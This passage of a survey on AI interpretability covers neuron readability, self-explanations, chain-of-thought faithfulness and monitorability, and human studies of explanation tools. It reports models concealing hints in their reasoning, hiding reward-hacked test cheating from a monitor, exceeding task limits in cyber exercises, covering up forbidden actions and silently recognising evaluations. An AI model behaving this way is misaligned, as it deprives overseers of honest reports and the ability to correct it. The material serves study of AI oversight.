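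### Kästner and Crook's case for the whole system

The circuits found so far cover small parts of a model. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that developers need to understand how the whole system works. In their view, most explainable AI explains one output or one component at a time, and collecting more of these explanations doesn't show how the parts work together. They argue that a system is safe only if people can anticipate what it will do in new settings, which requires knowing its functional organisation. They conclude that researchers should investigate a network as biologists investigate an organism, by coordinating many methods to find out how it is organised.

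An example from medicine makes this plausible. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the blood can predict that it will build up in a patient with kidney failure, even if nobody has tried it on such a patient. The doctor couldn't predict this just from knowing how previous patients responded.

The withholding circuit gives an even better reason to worry about partial explanations. Someone who had studied only steps 1 and 2 would have known correctly how Claude 3.5 Haiku picks an answer. But she would have predicted that it would still pick the right one after a statement of harmful intent, and she would have been wrong about half the time because the information she needed was outside the circuit she had studied.

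Kästner and Crook go too far in claiming that only knowledge of a model's whole organisation is enough. Gao and colleagues understood only one small circuit when they predicted that a model would misplace closing brackets in very long lists. Smith and colleagues' linear probe still worked on requests disguised in new ways, although nobody knew how the model was organised, and it did better than the method meant to reveal that organisation. Kästner and Crook could fairly reply that a new disguise for a familiar kind of request isn't much of a new setting. But nobody understands the whole organisation of a large language model, so nobody can test whether such understanding would do better in more unusual settings.

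Knowing the relevant mechanism can help developers predict a model's behaviour where its past behaviour is a poor guide. However, it is hard to know which mechanisms are relevant before something goes wrong.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

After results like those of Smith and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it also stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing, and most techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, such as long chains of reasoning and agents that use tools.

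The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. For much of 2024 it had tried to lower reconstruction error while keeping few features active, but nobody could say how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be. It now recommends choosing a concrete task, trying simple methods such as prompting and probing, and using more complex ones only if those fail. The task can still be about understanding. Researchers might, for instance, use an explanation to find a small change to a prompt that should stop a model from deceiving people, then test it. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

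Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for much more. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that researchers can rarely plan the most important breakthroughs by starting from a use and working backward, and that Newton and Darwin could not have done so. This is a good reason for some researchers to keep working on basic questions, but it doesn't help developers who have to decide this year whether to release a model.

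Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. It had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

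Lindsey stresses how urgent the need has become more than Google DeepMind's team did. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's reasoning is visible in its writing, developers will depend more on its activations, whether or not anyone can fully explain them.

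### Cammarata's claim that neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. He claimed that researchers can read most neurons directly, without first training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder. He had earlier helped build the case against this view, when an OpenAI project he started found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

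Much of Cammarata's argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the standard example of polysemanticity. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. He also trained versions of the network with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were readable, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved versions.

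In his view, most neurons that seem to do several jobs started with one job and developed the others from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

Cammarata's main figures for modern language models come from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. About 90% of these units had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures are only a rough indication because they depend on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one job.

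Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. These can differ. The neuron for "John", for example, is active in unrelated contexts but contributes the same name in each. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports that three other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had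 taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may differ so widely because they measure different things. A developer could correctly label nearly every neuron and still understand very little of how the neurons together produce an answer.

### What readable neurons let developers predict and change

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and then checked what could be predicted from the descriptions. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test. The description of a neuron that responds to Colorado should be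 enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones, but a developer might need to know whether the neuron also fires for Utah.

In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo, so the descriptions capture much of what single neurons contribute. But the test doesn't show how well descriptions of all the neurons would work together. Small errors in one layer's simulated neurons would give the next layer's simulations the wrong inputs, and the errors may grow.

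There are also many neurons to follow. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised components, and its predictions got only 2.9% worse. That still left 320 active neurons per layer for each word or word fragment, or thousands across the model. The 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, so the effect could be larger on rare behaviour, such as warnings about a particular drug.

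inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that these figures came from a single model and repeated the measurement on 23 open ones. With the same 2.9% limit, the share of neurons that a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons in total, so following its computation takes more work even though a smaller fraction of it is active.

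All these tests measure how well the behaviour of neurons can be predicted. None of them measures whether a developer with neuron descriptions can predict an assistant's answers to questions nobody has tried better than someone who has only seen its past answers. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the founders of the field hoped to anticipate problems, perhaps even in models that didn't exist yet. Readable neurons may help with this, but the evidence so far is about labelling neurons.

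The evidence on control is more direct. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open models using neurons they chose without labelled examples, based on what activates the neurons and what they contribute. This worked about as well as trained steering methods. It saves developers the training, but in AxBench even the best trained directions did worse than a well-written prompt. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than a keyword search.

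A label based on what activates a part of the network may also mislead developers about what changing that part will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. Developers who want to intervene should therefore examine these connections as well as the texts that activate the feature.

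Neurons have so far been more useful for checking whether other interventions worked. Developers sometimes try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, for example about hacking, and judge success by how badly it then does on a test. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of such models before and after unlearning, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A different prompt or a little more training might bring the knowledge back, so the low test scores did not show that developers controlled what the models knew.

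## Explanations that language models write about themselves

Tracing a circuit can take researchers hours, but asking a language model why it gave an answer takes seconds. Its reply is already in words and may mention something nobody had thought to test. However, a model writes about itself the same way it writes about anything else, so developers need separate evidence that its account is true.

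### Where the text comes from

A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, one word or word fragment at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for the next word. The text can therefore help to produce the answer. In a long multiplication, for example, the model can write down a partial result and use it later. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages text that helps to reach them. This training doesn't require the model to mention everything that influenced it, and the model still does a lot of computation in its activations between words.

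An explanation written after an answer can't have helped produce that answer. If the sedative user asks "Why tonight?", the assistant processes the conversation, including its own advice, and writes a reply. Its activations for the earlier words are still available, so the reply may contain real information about what led to the advice. But the assistant has also learned in training what people usually write when asked for their reasons, and it could produce a convincing reply from that alone.

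Developers can get a description of a model's activations from a second model, often a copy of the first. They insert the first model's activations into the second model's input and train the second model to answer questions about them. For instance, they might record activations while the first model reads a message about insomnia, ask the second what the message was about, and correct it if it answers "gardening". After training, they use the second model on activations whose content they don't know.

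### A correct account of the wrong method

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a simple case of a false self-explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

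*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes truthfulness, which means fitting the facts, from both faithfulness and plausibility. The model's account of addition is truthful and plausible, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but it isn't faithful. The model presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, and learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors in training, so nothing made its explanation match its method.

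Better writing doesn't make an explanation more faithful. A more capable model will probably write a clearer account of carrying the 1 in an addition, whether or not it added the numbers that way. There is more reason to expect a chain of thought to be faithful, because the answer can depend on it. But Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether models' outputs are faithful to the reasoning they provide.

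### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models a reason to choose a particular answer and checked whether the models mentioned it. Tests of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
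3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

If the model switches its answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its disclosure rate is 25%. Some answers would have changed without the hint, so careful versions of the test also correct for chance.

Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 hints toward particular answers on 13 reasoning tasks. Some prompts included worked examples in which the right option was always (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. The hints reduced the models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint.

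Later models did better but still left out most of the hints they used. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both disclosed hints less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so the omissions weren't due to brevity.

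Anthropic also found that rewarding an early version of the model for correct answers to hard problems made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. A developer who read only the chains of thought in those five settings would rarely have seen that the model had learned to follow the hints.

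These tests cover only influences that researchers plant, and most of the hints were very easy to use. A model that reads "I think the answer is B" can choose B without writing out any reasoning. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a version of the test with clues that models had to work through before using, and the models' chains of thought almost always showed that reasoning.

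The main lesson for developers is that a chain of thought can leave out things that influenced the model. If the assistant's reasoning about the sedative never mentions the user's cheerful tone, the tone may still have affected its answer.

### Six altered messages

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) judged a model's explanations by how well a reader can predict its other answers from them. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the model is right about penguins. The researchers defined an explanation's precision as the share of such predictions that match the model's answers. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no factual questions, where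 guessing would get 50%. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise.

Developers could run a small test of this kind on the assistant. Suppose it tells the user to stop taking her sedative tonight, then explains, "You had already decided to stop, so I supported your decision." One reader sees her message, the answer and this explanation, while another sees only the message and the answer. Both then read six altered versions of the message and predict, for each one, whether the assistant will tell the writer to stop tonight or to see a doctor first.

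| Altered message | With explanation | Without | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether to stop the sedative | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Has decided to stop a blood pressure drug, cheerful | Tonight | Doctor | Tonight |
| Has decided to stop the sedative, anxious | Tonight | Doctor | Doctor |
| Has decided to stop another sedative, cheerful | Tonight | Tonight | Tonight |
| Has decided to stop an antidepressant, cheerful | Tonight | Doctor | Tonight |
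| Asks whether to stop an antidepressant | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

The reader with the explanation gets five out of six right, and the other reader gets four. By the formula for normalised gain,

gain = (5/6 − 4/6) ÷ (1 − 4/6) = 0.5

The explanation closed half the gap between the second reader's score and a perfect one. But the third row suggests it may be unfaithful. The answers fit another rule at least as well, in which the assistant tells cheerful people to stop tonight and sends everyone else to a doctor. The explanation helped because, in this set, most people who had decided to stop were also cheerful.

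The developers could tell the two rules apart by adding a test case in which a cheerful user only asks whether to stop. If the assistant tells her to stop tonight, the explanation has failed badly, because a reader who believed it would have expected safe advice. It would also have led the developers to the wrong fix, since training the assistant to question settled decisions might not help this user.

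An unfaithful explanation can therefore help with prediction if the factor it cites correlates with the real one. Mayne and colleagues, who devised the gain formula, applied it to 18 recent models on about 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. The models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%. These explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a developer can't tell which ones by reading them.

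The result also depends on what the models are explaining. In *Would this change your answer?*, which concentrated on odd behaviour and mistakes, untrained models' explanations did not help forecasters. Developers most need explanations for cases like these, because when the assistant gives ordinary, sensible advice, a reader can often guess the advice and the reason for it.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

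The best argument for trusting a chain of thought applies to problems that the model can't solve without one. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that carries out the computation. If a model needs twenty steps to plan something and can do only three in its activations, most of the plan has to appear in the text.

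Researchers can check how much an answer depends on the chain of thought by altering the chain. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then let the model answer. This often changed the answer on some tasks but hardly ever did on others. More recently, Boppana and colleagues' probes could predict a model's answers to recall questions before it had written any reasoning, but not its answers to hard science questions. Developers therefore have more reason to trust a chain of thought when the problem is difficult for the model. The chain of thought for the sedative question probably deserves less trust, because the assistant could answer from memory and then write almost anything about how it got there.

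An incomplete chain of thought can still help developers catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned during training to cheat on coding tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

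The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but its chain of thought no longer showed it, so the developers lost their best means of noticing the problem. Some developers therefore avoid training on the chain of thought. Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) to clarify that it still did not train on the model's reasoning.

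Developers who leave the reasoning alone must tolerate content in it that they would never accept in an answer. The reasoning may also become less informative, because a model that gets better at solving problems in its activations depends less on writing anything down.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2

By late 2026 this was happening in the strongest models. The improvement that Lindsey reported in Claude Mythos 5.2 also reaches the public, because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI researchers found that GPT-6 Astra could do far more than its predecessors when prevented from reasoning in writing, including tasks that required an immediate numerical answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest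 that the length of task that models can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can work out what a model did. Astra performed a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about it. In different conditions, the monitor could read only Astra's chain of thought, only its actions and final output, or everything. The questions came in three forms:

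- Intervention tests change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced Astra's answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and ask which steps Astra took.
- Outcome tests ask about a property of the output that researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

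The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = share of true cases the monitor detects × share of false cases it clears

A monitor that detects 80% of the answers that a hint influenced and clears 90% of those that it didn't scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the answers at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also scored lower on Astra when it could see everything. Most of the gap with the chain of thought alone arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, this gap nearly closed in several tests with longer reasoning.

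The gap remained in one set of health questions, which tests the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers overall, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the opinion. This is a newer example of Turpin and colleagues' result, on a subject close to the sedative case. Yet Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A developer who read only Astra's chain of thought would have missed this evidence.

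With access to only actions and final outputs, the monitor did better on Astra than on Sol, but OpenAI doesn't consider all of that gain real. In one test, the difference at medium effort came mainly from two Sol cases that the monitor misjudged. A monitorability score depends on both the monitor's skill and the text, so a change in the score may come from either.

OpenAI ran a separate test of how far a model can shape its written reasoning, or chain of thought, when a user asks it to. The test adds an instruction about the chain of thought to a standard problem, such as writing it only in lower-case letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens (words and word fragments) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a factual question and told it to think about something else. Astra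 wrote about sunlight on a desk and still answered correctly, so it can't have found the answer through the reasoning it wrote.

High scores on this test make a chain of thought less trustworthy, although they don't show that a model distorts its reasoning without being asked. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes chain-of-thought controllability in its review of Anthropic's latest system card, so the ability is now a concern at both companies. OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra has so much more of it. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and it found that the ability grew along with the capacity to work without written reasoning. Avoiding such pressure, which Baker and colleagues described as a mistake, may therefore not be enough to keep the chain of thought trustworthy.

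OpenAI has also seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. If it can't, Astra must still solve hard problems with reasoning that a monitor can read. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that several of OpenAI's claims seem unjustified, including its claims that Astra lacks this ability. The objection has some merit, because failing to find an ability is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

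OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that its worst results came mostly from tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, for example, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI identified this misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, and Astra's are less informative, so some of the improvement might be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. If false alarms were rare, this could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. That seems unlikely, though the size of the real improvement is uncertain.

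Reassuring text can also accompany bad behaviour. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises and examined a group of runs in which Astra was especially likely to go beyond its task. In every one of these runs, Astra's chain of thought included reasoning about the limits of the task, yet Astra still often broke them. A developer who relied on this reasoning to predict that Astra would stay within its limits would often have been wrong.

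### Asking about the activations

OpenAI is investigating activation-based methods as an alternative to reading chains of thought. Developers can ask a model trained to describe activations any question about them in plain language, whereas a linear probe detects only the property it was trained on.

Anthropic published a method of this kind, activation oracles, in December 2025. Its researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, using many different kinds of question so that the models might handle new ones. In some tests, the oracles could recover information that fine-tuning had built into a model, such as facts about an invented person, even when it didn't appear in the text the model was reading, so they weren't just summarising the text.

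Some evidence also suggests that models can report on their activations without special training. In an October 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and false alarms were very rare. A developer who relied on these reports would have missed about four out of five of the changes.

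Descriptions from a second model have revealed things that a chain of thought left out. Anthropic used a model that turns activations into text when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of test sessions the model represented that it was being evaluated without saying so. OpenAI found written signs of such awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated coding tasks. The models and tests differ, so the two figures don't show which model is more aware of being tested, but any count based on written reasoning misses the unwritten cases.

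The second model's description is also written by a language model, so it can sound plausible and still be wrong, like the explanations it is meant to check. If the activations show that a message concerns sedatives, the second model might add "withdrawal" because the two subjects often appear together. Its training doesn't prevent this, because developers can correct it only on questions whose answers they know, and nobody knows exactly what the assistant was representing when it gave its advice.

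To test a description, developers can give the second model activations from a similar message about vitamins and check that "withdrawal" disappears from the description. They can also ask another model to guess the description from the user's message alone, to see how much the activations added. Since a property can be present in activations without affecting the output, they can also weaken the supposed representation of withdrawal and see whether the assistant's advice changes. Only this last test provides evidence about why the assistant gave the advice, and therefore about whether its stated reasons could ever be the ones it acted on.

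If the second model finds nothing about withdrawal, the developers could ask the assistant in a new conversation what happens when someone suddenly stops taking that sedative. If the assistant describes the seizures correctly, it had the knowledge but failed to use it, so a better prompt might be enough.

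## Experiments in which people use explanations to predict and debug models

An explanation can be accurate and still not help the person who reads it. Developers might misunderstand a correct description of their model's activations, or understand it and still be no better at predicting the model's next answer. Researchers therefore test explanations by giving them to people and measuring how well those people can predict or debug the model.

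### How to test an explanation on people

Suppose the bank wants to know whether Shapley values help its developers predict the credit model's decisions. It shows some of them 16 past applications with the model's decisions and the Shapley values, then asks them to predict its decisions on 30 new applications. They get 80% right. The bank can't conclude much from that result until it has dealt with several problems.

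People learn from examples even without explanations, so another group has to see the same 16 applications and decisions without the scores. The new applications must also come without scores, because explanations often reveal the model's decision. A LIME explanation, for example, usually includes the probability that the model assigned. The bank must mark the predictions against the model's actual decisions, so "refuse" is the right answer if the model would refuse a reliable borrower. Half the new applications should be ones that the model gets wrong, so that people can't predict its decisions just by judging applicants well.

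A fake explanation is another useful control, since people may concentrate harder when they have something extra to look at. The participants should resemble the people who will use the method, because a result from members of the public may not hold for engineers who work on the model every day.

### Predicting outputs with and without explanations

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first tests to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The students predicted a network's outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation:

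- LIME's scores for words or other features
- a short rule that almost guarantees the output, from a method called Anchor
- a series of edits that ends in a different output
- a prototype, meaning a known example that the network treats as similar
- all of these together

LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Prototypes raised it by nearly 10 points, with a similar margin, when students had to predict the output for an altered version of an explained input. The other 18 comparisons showed no clear effect, though with margins this wide, a real gain of five points could go undetected. On average, one in 20 comparisons would look significant by chance, so the two positive results could also be due to chance.

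The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether a student would answer correctly. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but produced no clear gain.

One review shows how a sensible explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The network classified "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough to produce that output. The students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed a few other words. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions for this review were right.

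In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online to test six attribution methods on image classifiers. Each person saw one kind of explanation or none. This avoids a weakness of Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design, in which practice might account for part of a gain. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without explanations. The three tasks used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, one that sorted leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart, and one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

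Normalised gain puts the two studies on one scale. The image rows show the best of the six methods, averaged over the three sessions.

| Study | Task | Method | Right without | Right with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Census records | LIME | 70.7% | 82.0% | 0.38 |
| Hase and Bansal | Film reviews | LIME | 62.7% | 63.7% | 0.03 |
| Hase and Bansal | Altered inputs of both kinds | Prototypes | 63.1% | 72.7% | 0.26 |
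| Colin and colleagues | Huskies and wolves | GradCAM | 61.6% | 82.5% | 0.54 |
| Colin and colleagues | Leaves | Plain gradients | 75.2% | 84.8% | 0.39 |
| Colin and colleagues | Foxes | Plain gradients | 59.9% | 60.0% | 0.00 |

Colin and colleagues think the heat maps failed on the fox task because they show where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. If a map highlights snow, people can guess how the classifier uses it, but if it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, they still don't know what about the ears matters. The more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped. Standard faithfulness scores, which measure how much the output changes when software removes the highlighted pixels, were a poor guide to which methods helped people. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the highest-scoring methods helped least.

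Models that are readable by design don't always help people predict outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public used a simple model to estimate the prices of New York apartments. In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted its output best, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer.

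Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this in the coefficients stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments. People who could see the coefficients also did better in an experiment where they had estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. A developer could easily do the same by writing down what she expects before she opens an explanation.

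### Persona scores before a conversation

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested the MIT interface for people designing chatbots. The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The interface measured how far the model's activations at the end of the instructions lay along persona vectors for traits such as empathy and sycophancy. About half the participants saw these scores in a chart before they started chatting.

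Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more honest and empathetic, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that the goal was to help people identify risks while they are still shaping the AI. But everyone made these forecasts before the chart appeared, so the study can't show whether the chart improves forecasts.

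The researchers also compared the forecasts with the persona scores, not with what the chatbots later said. When they tested the scores on instructions written to express a trait at five levels, the level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy, but a little over half for sycophancy and 34% for making things up. Where a participant's forecast differed from the sycophancy score, the forecast may sometimes have been right.

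People who saw the chart trusted their chatbots more than people who did not (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), and rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. But they were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, revised their instructions no more often, and ended up with similar chatbots. Trusting a chatbot more without being better able to predict it could do harm. One participant reported that the chart showed honesty as a low priority despite explicit instructions, and that the chatbot then said something false. Researchers could test whether such warnings are reliable by having both groups predict particular replies after the chart appears, then checking the predictions against the conversations.

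### Finding faults in a model

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for faults. The researchers had built six common problems into a task based on census data. For example, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so that predicted income jumped at that age. Some participants used SHAP and others used the curves of a generalised additive model.

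Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the questions pointed to the affected features and the researchers counted any expression of doubt as a success. Only four noticed the problem with age. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

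Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with labels rearranged to make the least important features look the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were about as willing as the others to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for readable models. Both studies show how professionals misread explanations, but everyone in them used a tool, so they can't establish whether people would have found fewer faults without one.

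In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on an x-ray, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the shortcut to a new image switched a flawed classifier's output to the associated class more than 85% of the time. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts.

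The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes.

| Explanation | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
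| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV gave the flawed model a median rating below 3. People who knew nothing about the shortcuts still rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one when they had SmoothGrad or TCAV, so the results are a little less bleak than the paper's title suggests. But a rating of 3 is neutral and wouldn't stop a release.

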